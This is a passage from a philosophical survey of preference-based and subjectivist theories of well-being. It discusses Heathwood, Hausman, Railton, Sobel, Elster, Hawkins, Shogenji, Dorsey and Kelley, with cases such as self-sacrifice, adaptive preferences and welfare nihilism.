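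One could also accept the awkward result that the cure benefits the man on the train. Heathwood accepts similar results in some other cases. On his view, a terrorist who wants above all to make children suffer, and succeeds, is well off. He argues that this is part of what makes the situation so outrageous, since we could hardly resent the injustice of the terrorist's good fortune if he were doing badly. He thinks our revulsion reflects other standards for judging lives, such as virtue and dignity. This is fairly persuasive about the terrorist, who delights in his success, but the man on the train doesn't know about the cure and feels nothing from it. If the cure benefited him, a friend could do him a favour by secretly paying the stranger's medical bills, and it would be odd to call that a favour to him.

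### Self-sacrifice

A person sacrifices her own good for someone else's only if she chooses freely, knowing that another option would be better for her. Mark Overvold argued in 1980 that some preference theories make such sacrifice impossible. If whatever she most wants, knowing the facts, is best for her because she wants it, then every informed and voluntary choice serves her interests, even a choice to give up her life.

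Even if the theory counts only a person's preferences about her own life, it may still rule out self-sacrifice. A person who makes a sacrifice often wants to be the one who makes it, or wants to act as she thinks she should, and these are preferences about her own life.

The sum version can account for some self-sacrifices. In Heathwood's variation on the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and you can divert it only onto a track where it will kill you. You decide that their lives matter as much as yours and pull the lever. On the ranking version you did what was best for you, but on the sum version you did not, because a longer life would have brought you many more of the things you wanted.

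Heathwood's next case has lower stakes but is harder for the theory. You and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza, and you let your friend have it by saying that you couldn't eat another thing. Your craving lasts all evening, but you wouldn't reverse your choice at any point. You lose no other satisfactions by giving up the slice, and you have the outcome you most prefer throughout the evening. Yet you still seem to have given up something for your friend.

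Parfit describes another problem with adding up satisfied desires. Suppose someone injects you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, and gives you a lifetime's supply. The drug is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The sum of your satisfied desires rises enormously, but it is hard to see how your life has improved. Parfit suggests counting only global preferences, which concern one's life as a whole or a large part of it, since you may prefer a life without the drug. Heathwood notes that this brings back the problem raised by the trolley case. Someone who diverts the trolley onto herself may also prefer, taking her life as a whole, the life that ends there.

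Heathwood's own solution is to distinguish two senses of "desire". In an example he takes from Justin Gosling, a man is longing for a country walk when a note arrives from a depressed acquaintance. With a sinking heart, he goes to keep the acquaintance company. He must have wanted to go in one sense, since he went freely, but in another sense he didn't, because nothing about the visit appealed to him. Heathwood calls the state that disposes someone to act a behavioural desire. Its strength depends on what the person would choose over what, which suggests that such desires can only be ranked. The other kind of desire is genuine attraction, which involves finding something appealing and being at least somewhat enthusiastic about it. Its strength depends on how attracted the person is. On Heathwood's theory, only genuine attraction matters to welfare.

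The theory now gives the expected answer about the pizza. Your friend's having the slice held little appeal for you, so you missed out on something that attracted you and got something you merely chose. Parfit's addict gains nothing from his dose if he takes it without relish. The distinction also explains why giving up smoking can make a month worse. A smoker who resists constant cravings does what he most prefers at every moment, but the cigarette is what attracts him. If an unrelated aneurysm kills him at the end of the month, he would have been better off smoking. Because Heathwood places no limit on what may attract a person, the fan still benefits when his team wins.

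The main drawback of Heathwood's theory is that attraction is not what economists mean by preference. A person's preference ranking, in the economist's sense, also reflects duties she performs against her own interests, which Sen calls "commitment". Bonnie ranks babysitting above an evening with her friends, but on Heathwood's theory the evening out may be better for her, and neither her choices nor her ranking will reveal this. Heathwood concedes that attraction is harder to measure than choice, but replies that making welfare easy to measure does not make a theory of welfare more likely to be true. He is right, but then economists cannot use his theory to show that people are better off whenever they get something they rank higher.

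The theory also affects what counts as a sacrifice. Heathwood allows that if you would be delighted to see your friend eat the pizza, and would feel guilty eating it yourself, handing it over may be in your own interest. This is sensible when so little is at stake. But suppose a mother goes hungry all winter so that her children can eat, and her joy in feeding them is more intense than her misery. The theory implies that she has sacrificed nothing, while a colder mother who did the same from duty would have sacrificed a great deal. Perhaps the loving mother is the luckier of the two, but many people would say that she still gladly gave up a large part of her own good.

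A being that lacked such attractions would have no welfare. Heathwood imagines a chess player who aims to win and is good at it, but feels no enthusiasm for winning and doesn't mind losing, rather like IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. He concludes that winning doesn't make this player better off. Anyone who thinks that achieving one's aims is good in itself will see this as an objection to his view, but Heathwood thinks it confirms the view.

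### The preference to be badly off

Heathwood's 2005 paper also discusses a case from Richard Kraut. A man who feels guilty about his past crimes wants to punish himself, so he finds an arduous, boring and insignificant job. The job makes him miserable, and getting what he wanted is plainly bad for him.

According to Heathwood, the sum version can also imply that the man is badly off. To be bored is to want to be doing something else, so each day at work frustrates many of his desires. The only desire he satisfies is his desire to be badly off. That satisfaction must be smaller than the combined frustrations, because otherwise he would not be badly off and the desire would not be satisfied.

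Suppose a person wants to be badly off more than he wants anything else. At some moment he has two frustrated desires, each of intensity 3, and a desire of intensity 10 that his welfare at that moment be negative.

- If he gets this wish, his welfare is −3 − 3 + 10 = 4. That is positive, so he does not get it.
- If he does not get this wish, his welfare is −3 − 3 − 10 = −16. That is negative, so he does get it.

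Either assumption leads to a contradiction. If the wish has intensity 2, no contradiction arises, because his welfare is −4 and he is miserable, as he wished. In general, a contradiction arises whenever −w ≤ R < w, where R is the balance of his other desires and w is the intensity of the wish.

The ranking version has a similar problem, though it uses no numbers. Suppose a woman prefers x to y only because x would be worse for her. According to the theory, x is better for her because she prefers it. If she accepts this, she has reason to prefer y instead. But if she then prefers y, y is better for her, and she has reason to switch back.

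Heathwood replies that this kind of paradox is a problem for everyone, whatever the truth about welfare. Someone whose only desire is that none of his desires be satisfied gets what he wants if and only if he doesn't. Perhaps nobody can have just one desire, or perhaps the contradiction shows that this desire is impossible. Heathwood expects that whatever resolves the general paradox will also resolve the one about welfare.

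A hedonist would naturally think the analogy is weaker than it looks. She can agree that the desire to have no satisfied desires is puzzling and still find nothing puzzling about Kraut's criminal, who wants to be badly off. If the criminal is in enough pain, he is badly off and has what he wanted. On the preference theory, this intelligible, if unhappy, wish may be impossible to have. Ben Bradley argued in 2007 that no defence of preference theories against the paradox fully succeeds.

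Heathwood's 2019 theory of attraction makes the paradox arise in fewer cases. Kraut had granted that the criminal doesn't want to punish himself in any ordinary sense of "want", but argued that a desire theorist can't use this as a defense, because she counts whatever people voluntarily seek. Heathwood counts only what attracts them. If the criminal takes the job because he thinks he deserves it, and nothing about being badly off appeals to him, his wish adds nothing to his welfare and no contradiction follows. The paradox remains for anyone who is strongly attracted to the prospect of being badly off.

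### Preferences as evidence

Each of these repairs keeps the claim that satisfying some set of desires makes a person better off. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, give up that claim but try to preserve the use of preferences in welfare economics. Cost-benefit analysts commonly ask how much people would be willing to pay for a policy, infer from the answer what they prefer, and use that to measure how much the policy would benefit them. Hausman and McPherson think preferences can serve this purpose even if welfare doesn't consist in satisfying them, because people's preferences reliably indicate what is good for them when they are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve those interests.

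According to Decancq's summary of Hausman's later book, well-informed and self-interested people prefer a thing because it is good for them, not the other way round. They therefore have only evidential authority over their own good, which makes the counterexamples much easier to handle. The walker's preference is poor evidence because she is misinformed, and the man on the train, the person who gives up the pizza and the guilty criminal were not trying to benefit themselves.

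In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch lists the conditions under which Hausman would treat a person's choices as evidence of what is good for her: she has true beliefs about her options, she judges competently what is good for her, and she is aiming at her own good. Someone who meets all three conditions will usually choose what is good for her, but this almost follows from the conditions themselves. The inference from choice to welfare depends mostly on her competence, which a sceptic about people's authority over their own good would question.

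Sarch (2015) argues in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that, even if preferences are evidence of welfare, Hausman and McPherson have not shown that self-interested preferences are reliable enough for economists' purposes, or that they are in some other sense the best evidence we have. These standards differ because the best available evidence can still be unreliable. For example, a village's only barometer is the best evidence its inhabitants have about tomorrow's weather, but it may be too inaccurate to justify cancelling the harvest.

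To show that an indicator is reliable, one would normally compare it with the thing it indicates. Hausman accepts that economists need some notion of what is good for people to treat preferences as evidence of it, but he denies that they need a philosophical theory. He thinks they can rely on platitudes, such as that enjoyment contributes to welfare and illness diminishes it. Hersch suggests that economists could check people's choices against these platitudes in familiar cases, find the kinds of situation in which people choose well, and then trust choices in similar situations where no platitude applies, such as choosing between cotton and polyester school uniforms.

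Hersch objects that the same procedure supports other measures. Platitudes suggest that people are often good judges of how satisfied they are with their lives, and help us identify when they are not. In one experiment, finding a dime on a copying machine made people report much greater happiness with their lives as a whole, though nobody thinks a dime improves a life that much. So surveys of life satisfaction can also be evidence of welfare under the right conditions, and we can't tell from the platitudes which measure to trust when surveys and choices disagree.

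Such disagreements do occur. Hersch describes a study by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman in which colonoscopy patients reported their pain throughout the procedure. Their ranking of the experience afterwards, which Hersch treats as their preference, barely correlated with its length (0.03), but correlated much better (0.67) with the average of the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes. In a similar experiment with unpleasant noises, most people chose the longer of two exposures when it followed this pattern.

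A hedonist who adds up moments of discomfort will say that those people chose badly. A preference theorist may say that they got what was better for them, provided that they knew what they were choosing. Any measure of how reliable their preferences were therefore depends on a theory of welfare. On the simplest preference theory, a person's preferences are perfectly reliable by definition. On hedonism, their reliability is an empirical matter, and this experiment is evidence against it. Fumagalli similarly argues that generic claims about health and enjoyment cannot ground an evaluation where theories of welfare disagree. He adds that Hausman has acknowledged that the conditions for trusting preferences often do not all hold at once.

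We can know that something is good evidence without a theory of what it is evidence for. Someone can treat other people's coats as a sign of cold without a theory of heat, because on many days she can feel the cold herself. Similarly, we need no theory of welfare to see that someone who refuses a drink because she knows it contains arsenic has judged her interests well. Enough such cases justify some trust in people's judgment about similar matters. They give much less support to Freud's decision to refuse painkillers in order to think clearly, because clear thought and freedom from pain are both uncontroversially good, and there is no agreed answer against which to check his preference.

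Hausman's policy conclusions are correspondingly limited. Hausman (2022), in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare*, recommends only cautious use of preferences as indicators of well-being. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, argues that there is little reason to satisfy preferences where they are not good evidence of welfare. This is compatible with Bob's right to refuse the feeding tube, but that right gives his doctor no similar reason to bring about everything else he prefers, such as the recovery of a stranger he once met on a train.

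## Would better information or freer circumstances make preferences authoritative?

Hausman accounts for people's mistakes by treating their preferences only as evidence of what is good for them. More philosophers keep the claim that preferences make things good for people, but apply it to the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces this idea to John Stuart Mill, who thought that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one, leaving morality aside, that option does more for her well-being. If this is right, the thirsty walker by the polluted river is mistaken about her good, judged by what she herself would prefer if she knew about the pollution and reasoned well.

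### An informed self and an informed adviser

Harsanyi's version is the simplest and appeals to a person's deeper preferences. In his essay in the volume edited by Sen and Williams, he calls these her true preferences, as opposed to the manifest preferences shown in her behaviour, which may rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly thinks it is the best treatment. The best treatment is medicine A, so his informed preference is for A, although he has never actually preferred it.

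Ron's case is easy because he already wants to get well and only needs to know how. Choosing a career is harder. Suppose an orchestra and a law firm have both offered Clara a job, and she prefers the orchestra. But she is picturing the concerts and not the touring, and she thinks lawyers spend their days copying out contracts. On Harsanyi's account, the law firm would be better for her if she would prefer it once she knew what both jobs were like.

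But suppose the law attracts Clara mainly because it would teach her so much about how businesses and families work. A Clara who already knew everything might well prefer the orchestra for herself. This wouldn't show that the orchestra is better for the actual Clara, who has a great deal to learn and would love learning it.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this problem by turning the informed self into an adviser. Clara's adviser would be Clara-plus, who has Clara's psychology, complete and vivid knowledge of Clara and her circumstances, and no defects in her reasoning about means and ends. On Railton's view, Clara's good is what Clara-plus would want herself to want if she were about to be in Clara's position. Clara-plus has no use for more knowledge, but she can see that she would want it if she were Clara. Railton's own example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves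 milk. Lonnie-plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, however unappealing Lonnie finds them.

Railton defines a person's interests by what her adviser would want, but he does not think that the adviser's wanting something makes it good for her. Fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and his surroundings, and those facts explain why Lonnie-plus would recommend fluids. Railton compares the adviser to a physicist who knows all the relevant laws and assigns a probability of one fifth to a certain rate of radioactive decay. The physicist gives that figure because the probability is one fifth, and her opinion does not make it so. Clara-plus likewise reports what is good for Clara rather than deciding it. Many of the facts she reports are about Clara's own capacity to want and enjoy things,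 which is why the theory still counts as subjectivist, but Clara's present ranking has no special standing among them.

Harsanyi gives attitudes a larger role. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon had argued that people desire things like friendship because they understand that these are good for them. Harsanyi agrees that people usually desire something because they assume it will be good for them, but he thinks friendship is good for human beings only because it answers to their basic desires. He says it would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures who had no desire for company and could not enjoy it. Since these creatures lack both the desire for friendship and the ability to enjoy it, a hedonist would say that it is worthless to them only because they cannot enjoy it.

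### Can one person know what every life is like?

Besides salaries and working hours, Clara-plus needs to know what it would be like for Clara to have played the cello for thirty years, and what it would be like to have practised law for as long. In the 1990s Sobel and the philosopher Connie Rosati, among others, argued that no single person could have all the knowledge of this kind that the theory requires. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Someone who has already experienced many possible first kisses can no longer find out what another would be like for someone who had never kissed anyone.

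The same problem arises for careers. If Clara-plus lives through the orchestral life and then the legal one, she will experience the law as a former cellist. If she forgets the first life before she begins the second, she must eventually remember both to compare them, and it is hard to say how a person with two sets of memories would react, or why Clara should care. Railton suggested working out what a fully informed person would want by adding to her beliefs a little at a time. He conceded that this assumes the order in which she learns things makes no difference in the end, which he called "a big 'if'", and the order clearly does matter for first kisses.

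A defender can reply that Clara does not need to know about every possible life. She has two offers, and she could learn a lot by spending a week with some cellists and a week with some lawyers. That is good advice, but the theory is supposed to explain what makes one career better for her, which requires a fact about what she would want with full information. Railton allows that several options may be tied for best, and he could also allow that some cases have no answer. But these cases are likely to include choices about careers, marriage and children, which change the people who make them and are the choices where people most want to know what would be good for them.

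### Why should a subjectivist improve anyone's preferences?

Suppose that Clara-plus could know everything she needs to. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why a subjectivist should consult her at all. He compares the procedure to checking a watch's battery before relying on the watch for the time. The check makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter, because whatever the watch showed would be correct. A subjectivist thinks that Clara's preferences make things good for her, so he needs some other reason to correct them first.

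A defender of informed preferences might answer that they fit our judgments about particular cases better than actual preferences do. Enoch grants that they may, but thinks a theory also needs an independent rationale, since anyone can adjust a theory until it gives the answers he wants. He doesn't think it helps to point out that people who are unsure whether something would be good for them usually try to learn more about it. He thinks they do this because they believe there is already something to find out. He concludes that subjectivists have a natural reason to rely on actual preferences, which give hopeless answers, and no good reason to rely on informed ones. He makes an exception for those who admit that they are revising the ordinary concept of value, and Sobel observes that many leading defenders of the theory admit this.

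Sobel replies that the information is about the options, not their value. Suppose a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. In a sense, she wants to marry the man she imagines. If her desire would not survive an accurate impression of life with the real man, it is not a desire for that life as it would actually be. Subjectivists who think that getting what we want is good for us therefore have their own reason to ask whether we want the thing itself or only our mistaken idea of it.

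Sobel compares this with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between samples, vary the order, and make sure that she has not just brushed her teeth. They can do this without knowing which flavour she will prefer, and without assuming that there is a right flavour for her to like. She need not feel alienated from the result either. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be strange to refuse to ask on the grounds that the desires formed on hearing the answer would not be one's own.

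Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel seems to have shown that a subjectivist can want preferences to be accurate without secretly relying on an independent standard of good. But as a referee pointed out, the ice-cream case is unusually favourable to him, because the taster already wanted a flavour she would enjoy and only learns from the test how to get it. Sobel replies that Enoch does not distinguish between correcting beliefs about means and changing what someone wants for its own sake. That is an effective answer to Enoch, but others may still think the distinction matters. If Clara wants to play in an orchestra for its own sake, and would lose that desire after a vivid experience of the law, it is less obvious that she would have found out what she really wanted, since she may simply have changed.

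Sobel's defence also covers only one kind of improvement, which is correcting a person's misjudgements of her options. Harsanyi wants to set aside preferences that are not genuine, such as a compulsive hand-washer's preference for washing again, or a taste that someone persuades himself he has because it is fashionable. The hand-washer may know exactly what it is like to wash his hands. If his preference doesn't count, the reason is not that he has misjudged his option.

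### Narrow horizons

Hawkins argues in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* that many people need more than information to judge their lives well. One of her examples is Celie in Alice Walker's novel *The Color Purple*, whose husband beats her and constantly tells her that she is stupid and ugly. Celie knows that some women leave such husbands. With full information she would also know that she is intelligent, that people could love her and that she has a talent for sewing. But low self-esteem often persists after people correct the beliefs that produced it, which is why some highly successful people spend years in therapy. A fully informed Celie might see that other lives are happier and still not regard them as better for someone like her.

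Hawkins also develops Sen's example of a "dominated housewife". The woman is exhausted and lonely, and she is malnourished because men and boys in her community eat first. She believes that a woman ought to obey her husband. If that belief depended on a mistake about women's intelligence, information might remove it. But it may not depend on any factual belief. She could learn everything about the healthier and more pleasant lives that other women lead, and still reject those lives as improper.

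The philosopher L. W. Sumner tries to deal with such cases by requiring that a person's values be her own as well as informed. He favours John Christman's test of whether she would have resisted acquiring a value if she had paid attention to how she was acquiring it. Hawkins answers that a girl who trusts her loving parents might watch herself being taught obedience and see nothing to resist. We would object to one-sided teaching because we already value open inquiry, but nobody has yet taught her to value it.

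If a theorist stipulates that the idealised person has healthy self-esteem, Hawkins asks how much self-esteem is healthy. We usually decide that someone has too little by judging her choices to be bad for her, so we would need a view about which choices are good for her before we could specify the conditions under which her preferences determine what is good for her. Subjectivists have wanted to avoid this by using only conditions that the person herself would accept as improving her judgment. Nearly everyone accepts that information does, but Hawkins thinks far fewer people would say the same of self-esteem.

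Hawkins thinks that a subjectivist can deny that staying is good for the housewife, even if her informed preference is to stay. The subjectivist doesn't need an objective view about subservience to do so, because the housewife would appreciate the other life if she were living it and had the values that go with it. Hawkins proposes that a person with a good life must be able to recognise it as good, but that someone can have a bad life without being able to recognise it as bad. This is convincing about a woman who is hungry and sad. Its implications are less clear for a woman who has the same beliefs and is happy, since each life would then seem good to the woman living it.

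### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster, writing in the same volume as Harsanyi, uses it to discuss adaptive preferences, which people form without noticing, in response to what they can get. He contrasts these with preferences formed through character planning, in which someone deliberately trains herself to want what is available. Suppose the orchestra withdraws its offer, and within a week Clara believes she always found orchestral music dull. She is then like the fox. Elster would not object if she instead set out to find things to love about the law, as a Stoic might.

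Elster tentatively offers a test for telling the two apart. Let P₁ be a person's strict preferences when one set of options is open to her, and P₂ her strict preferences when a different set is open. There should be no x and y such that x P₁ y and y P₂ x. A preference may weaken into indifference, and indifference may become a preference, but a strict preference should not reverse. The fox may stop caring about grapes, but if he used to prefer raspberries to strawberries, he should not start preferring strawberries. Elster's example of a reversal is a man who, while free, would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but who, once he is inside and can no longer be free, would rather be a guard than anything else.

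The test uses only rankings, so it suits an ordinal theory, but it is easy to misapply. Clara might come to prefer the law because she has practised it and found it fascinating. That is an excellent reason for her ranking to reverse, so the test is informative only if she has learned nothing relevant in the meantime. The test also requires two rankings from the same person, and someone who has had the same few options all her life has never had occasion to form a second.

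On Elster's account, a person who adapts her preferences to her circumstances, like the fox who gives up on the grapes, may gain welfare but lose autonomy, so she isn't necessarily worse off than she thinks. He imagines that before the Industrial Revolution people ranked their own way of life highest, and that afterwards they ranked industrial life above the old one but wanted still more than they had. An ordinal utilitarian, he argues, has no grounds for recommending either state, because each is better according to the preferences people have when they are in it. If satisfaction could be measured, people might turn out to have become less satisfied. Elster thinks the change could still be worth it, because freeing people's wants from necessity can matter more than satisfying them.

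Sen's claim is about welfare itself. In a 1987 passage quoted by Hawkins, he says that people with little hope may learn to "take pleasure in small mercies", and that it would be a serious mistake to conclude that their deprivation does them little harm. Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes cases from India. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln for years, for less money than men received for lighter work, and did not protest because she accepted that this was how things were. In a desert region of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met women who had not thought of themselves as malnourished, or of their water as unsafe, until a government programme taught them otherwise. They then began to demand better from local officials. An informed-preference theory can easily explain what was wrong with the Andhra Pradesh women's earlier contentment, because they lacked facts about their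 own health, but it has more difficulty with Jayamma's acceptance of her pay, because she already knew what the men earned.

Some philosophers object that discounting such preferences is disrespectful. Outsiders see a woman accept a bad arrangement and infer that it has damaged her values, when she may only have made the best of her options. Uma Narayan makes this point about women of the Pirzada community in Delhi, who lived in seclusion and wore the veil. They complained about some of the restrictions, but they also valued the standing that their modesty gave them, and they knew what defiance would bring. The ordinal theory helps explain the outsiders' mistake. If a woman ranks staying with her husband above leaving with no money, it does not follow that she is content to stay, or that she would rank staying above leaving with an income.

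Elizabeth Barnes raises a similar objection about disability. Many disabled people say that their lives go well and that they would not want to be non-disabled, and other people often dismiss this as adaptation. But everyone's preferences adapt to circumstances, so if adaptation alone discredited disabled people's testimony, it would also discredit the testimony of tall or left-handed people. To know that adaptation has misled someone, we need an independent reason to think that her situation is bad for her. There plainly was such a reason in the case of the malnourished women. Without one, calling a preference "adaptive" gives us no reason to trust our own view of a life over that of the person who has lived it.

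The objection has less force against someone who doubts that a preference is good evidence of welfare but does not intend to override it. Jayamma can be entitled to keep her job at the kiln even if it is bad for her, and it does not insult her to say that she should have been paid more.

### Changing one's values for one's own good

People can also adapt their values on purpose, and Shogenji asks when they should in *Reshaping Values for Your Own Good* (2025). He rejects the informed-desire theory because a desire that a person would have if she were informed, but does not have, may be as alien to her as someone else's. On his view, a person's life goes well at a given time to the extent that the conditions she is aware of match what she values at that time. Her values can still be defective, because pursuing them may change them. Suppose a man values a life of idle pleasure and a career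 in music equally. He will predictably grow bored if he chooses idleness, but will come to love the work if he becomes a musician.

Shogenji compares the two lives by judging each by the values the man would have while living it. W(x | x) is his well-being in x, judged this way. He will regret choosing x, in Shogenji's sense, if W(x | x) < W(y | y) for some available y. Here the life in music is better, even if he would have despised its discipline had he become an idler. When no such y exists, the choice is "ratified", and more than one choice may be ratified. Clara might love being a cellist, and might equally have loved being a lawyer, for reasons so different that neither life is better than the other. Shogenji thinks she can then choose either without regret.

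This gives useful advice about careers. It also supports the conclusion Hawkins wanted about the housewife, whose well-being in another life, judged by the values she would have there, may be much greater than it is now. But these comparisons require more than rankings. The housewife has one ordering now and would have a different one later, and neither shows how a life at the top of one compares with a life at the top of the other.

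Adaptation is also less of a problem on this theory than it would be for Sen or Elster. If a drug made the housewife delighted with her hunger and her husband's authority, her life would closely match her values, possibly more closely than it would if she left. Elster says we do not want to solve social problems with tranquillisers. Shogenji gives no weight to intuitions about cases when he assesses theories, so he could accept the result. Those who do trust such intuitions will think he has described contentment and left out part of what makes a life good for someone.

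### Who decides what she would want?

Shogenji also objects that Railton's adviser, Clara-plus, needs to know what she is advising about. She might want Clara to become a lawyer so that Clara could support their sister. That may be admirable, but it does not make a legal career better for Clara. If we tell Clara-plus to consider only Clara's good, she needs some idea of what that good is, which the theory was supposed to supply. Railton can answer that Clara-plus's ordinary concern for herself is enough, because she is choosing as if she were about to become Clara. But even when people choose for themselves, concern for others, such as a sister, can affect their choice.

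Even if the theory escapes this objection, Clara-plus is hypothetical. Someone has to estimate what she would say, and Clara's parents may be as confident about it as Clara is. Harsanyi says that to learn whether a drug addict would be better off giving up his drug, we have to find out what the addict himself thinks after careful reflection, and we should accept his answer either way. Economists have tried to infer such reflective preferences from people's choices, with mixed results. Shogenji suggests that a future AI program might serve as an informed adviser by asking people pertinent questions, though it too would need a conception of well-being.

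Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that people who claim to know what someone's "real" self wants can coerce her in its name and tell her she is free. An informed-preference theory does not justify such coercion, because it concerns what is good for Clara and leaves open who may decide. Her parents could be right about what she would want and still have no right to turn down the orchestra on her behalf. But the theory makes it easier for them to present their own opinion as hers, and she cannot refute them by saying what she prefers.

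Choosing the ideal conditions is a deeper problem than estimating what a person would want under them. Rosati proposes, in Sobel's summary, that the conditions should be ones that the actual person finds authoritative when she is sober and aware. Clara might then say that she trusts what she would want after a year in each job, with enough sleep and without her parents in the room. She would be judged by a standard she chose herself. But the housewife may refuse to count any condition as an improvement if it would lead her to question obedience, and the theory then has no way to correct her. If a theorist imposes the condition anyway, he may well be right about what is good for her, but he can no longer claim to rely only on her authority.

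## Do a person's judgments about her good settle what it is?

Preferences, even well-informed ones, combine a person's concern for herself with everything else she cares about. Bonnie prefers to babysit, but she judges that an evening with her friends would be better for her. If something in Bonnie determines what is good for her, this judgment seems a stronger candidate than her preference, because only the judgment is about her good.

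Judgment subjectivists hold that something is good for a person because she believes, under suitable conditions, that it is good for her. Dorsey defended this view in *Subjectivism without Desire* (2012). If he is right, a person has constitutive authority over her good simply by having beliefs about it.

### From alienation to judgment

In *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments against Judgment Subjectivism*, Kelley (2021) sets out Dorsey's argument before attacking its conclusion. Dorsey starts from the premise that a person's good cannot be alien to her, and adds that something can be alien to her even if she wants it. For example, a recovering addict may desire a drug but not value taking it. Telling her that the drug is good for her would alienate her from her own good, because taking it conflicts with her values. Dorsey concludes that only the attitudes that make up a person's values can determine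 what is good for her. He then argues that to value something in the relevant self-interested way is to believe that it is good for oneself.

The restriction to self-interested valuing is useful. Dorsey may value the mending of a stranger's broken leg, but not in the way he values being a philosopher. Likewise, the man on the train can want the stranger to recover without believing that her recovery would be good for him, so on this restricted view her cure does not make his life go better.

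A desire theorist could reply that the drug does the addict a little good and much more harm, since it would ruin everything else she wants. But the addict may deny that satisfying the craving would do her any good, and the desire theorist is then measuring her good by a desire she disowns.

The step from valuing to belief is weaker. The addict believes that sobriety is good for her, but she may also wish she did not have the craving, and feel proud of each week she resists it. The example does not show which of these attitudes matters. A person can also believe that something is good for her without being attracted to it. Suppose a book persuades the woman who feels no attraction to her devoted friends that friendship is good for her. Judgment subjectivism then implies that her friendships are good for her because she believes they are, even though nothing about them appeals to her and they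 therefore do not meet Railton's requirement.

On Dorsey's theory, x is good for a person if and only if she would believe that it is, given coherent beliefs about her good and full consideration of x. He adds these conditions because a sincere belief may conflict with her other beliefs or rest on too little thought about x. For example, someone may believe that being a philosopher is good for him without believing this of the activities that make up a philosopher's life. Someone else may think philosophy is good for her only because she expects it to bring fame and fortune. Coherence doesn't determine which belief the first philosopher should give up, so there may be no answer to whether his career is good for him.

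These conditions resemble those in informed-preference theories, but Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of such conditions have overlooked the different roles the conditions can play. On his view, a person's actual values determine her good, and the conditions reveal what those values are. The woman hoping for fame does not need her values corrected, because she never valued philosophy as it really is.

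The theory also has a plausible implication about the guilty criminal who takes a miserable job to punish himself. He thinks the job is bad for him, so getting it does not make him better off. Davies (2023), in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, accepts that theories based on people's judgments about their good can avoid the paradox about wanting to be badly off, but constructs another that is harder for them to avoid. In his example, Pythagoras judges that it would be good for him if fewer than ten of his judgments about his good were satisfied. Nine others have been, so this one is satisfied only if it is not, because satisfying it would bring the total to ten, and it would be satisfied if the total stayed at nine. When the rest of his life is neutral on balance, judgment subjectivism does not settle whether his life as a whole went well, badly or neither. Davies thinks such an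 attitude is odd but not unrealistic. Still, puzzles of this kind seem likely to affect many theories that let people have attitudes towards the success of their own attitudes, and they would matter in few lives.

### People who think nothing is good for them

A judgment subjectivist, unlike a preference theorist, can agree with John that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God, provided his belief would survive full consideration. Kelley asks what the judgment subjectivist should say about welfare nihilists, who think that nothing is good or bad for anyone.

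Felicity becomes a welfare nihilist after a graduate seminar on the metaphysics of value. She later marries someone kind, is exceptionally happy in the marriage, raises children who love her, and becomes an expert pianist. She dies painlessly at eighty-five, with her loved ones around her. Her beliefs about her good are coherent, because she has none that could conflict, and we can suppose she has considered everything fully. Judgment subjectivism therefore implies that nothing after the seminar did her any good.

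Mallory reaches the same conclusion in a similar seminar but ends up in a secret prison, where her captors torture her every day. Her partner divorces her and her children despise her. Dorsey does not discuss what is bad for people, so Kelley extends the theory in the natural way, counting a thing as bad for someone if she would believe, under the proper conditions, that it is. It follows that the torture is not bad for Mallory, and that neither woman's life goes better than the other's after their seminars. Yet someone who had just become a nihilist, choosing between these two futures for her own sake alone, surely ought not to be indifferent.

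A defender may doubt that Felicity is possible, since it is unclear why she would marry if she did not think marriage would be good for her. Kelley answers that she may want pleasure for its own sake and expect marriage to bring it. Real philosophers have also held such views. On one reading, Moore denied that anything is good *for* anyone, and Bart Streumer argues that all normative judgments are false.

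Perhaps Mallory, in struggling against her captors, already judges that torture is bad for her, whatever she says about metaphysics. But if wanting to avoid something is enough for judging it bad, wanting something should be enough for judging it good. The addict would then judge that the drug is good for her, and Dorsey could no longer use her as his main example.

Another defence is that Felicity would abandon her nihilism if she were fully informed and fully rational. Kelley replies that if the information includes facts about what is good for her, those facts do not depend on her beliefs, which contradicts the theory's central claim. If the information excludes such facts, it is hard to see why it would be irrational for her to keep believing that nothing is good for her. He then imagines a Felicity who starts with no opinion about welfare. She notices that she does not believe that anything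 is good for her, becomes convinced of judgment subjectivism, and infers that nothing is good for her. A judgment subjectivist can't fault any step in her reasoning.

She could accept Kelley's conclusions about Felicity and Mallory, since they do not contradict her theory. But hedonists, preference theorists and objective list theorists can all explain why Felicity's life went better than Mallory's. Since they agree on this despite disagreeing about so much else, anyone who denies it needs a very strong argument, and the case of the addict does not provide one.

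### What is the judgment about?

Suppose Norma believes that music is good for her. If "good for her" means "something she believes to be good for her", then she believes that she believes music is good for her. Replacing "good for her" again gives a belief about a belief about a belief, and however often we repeat this, we never find anything she believes about music itself.

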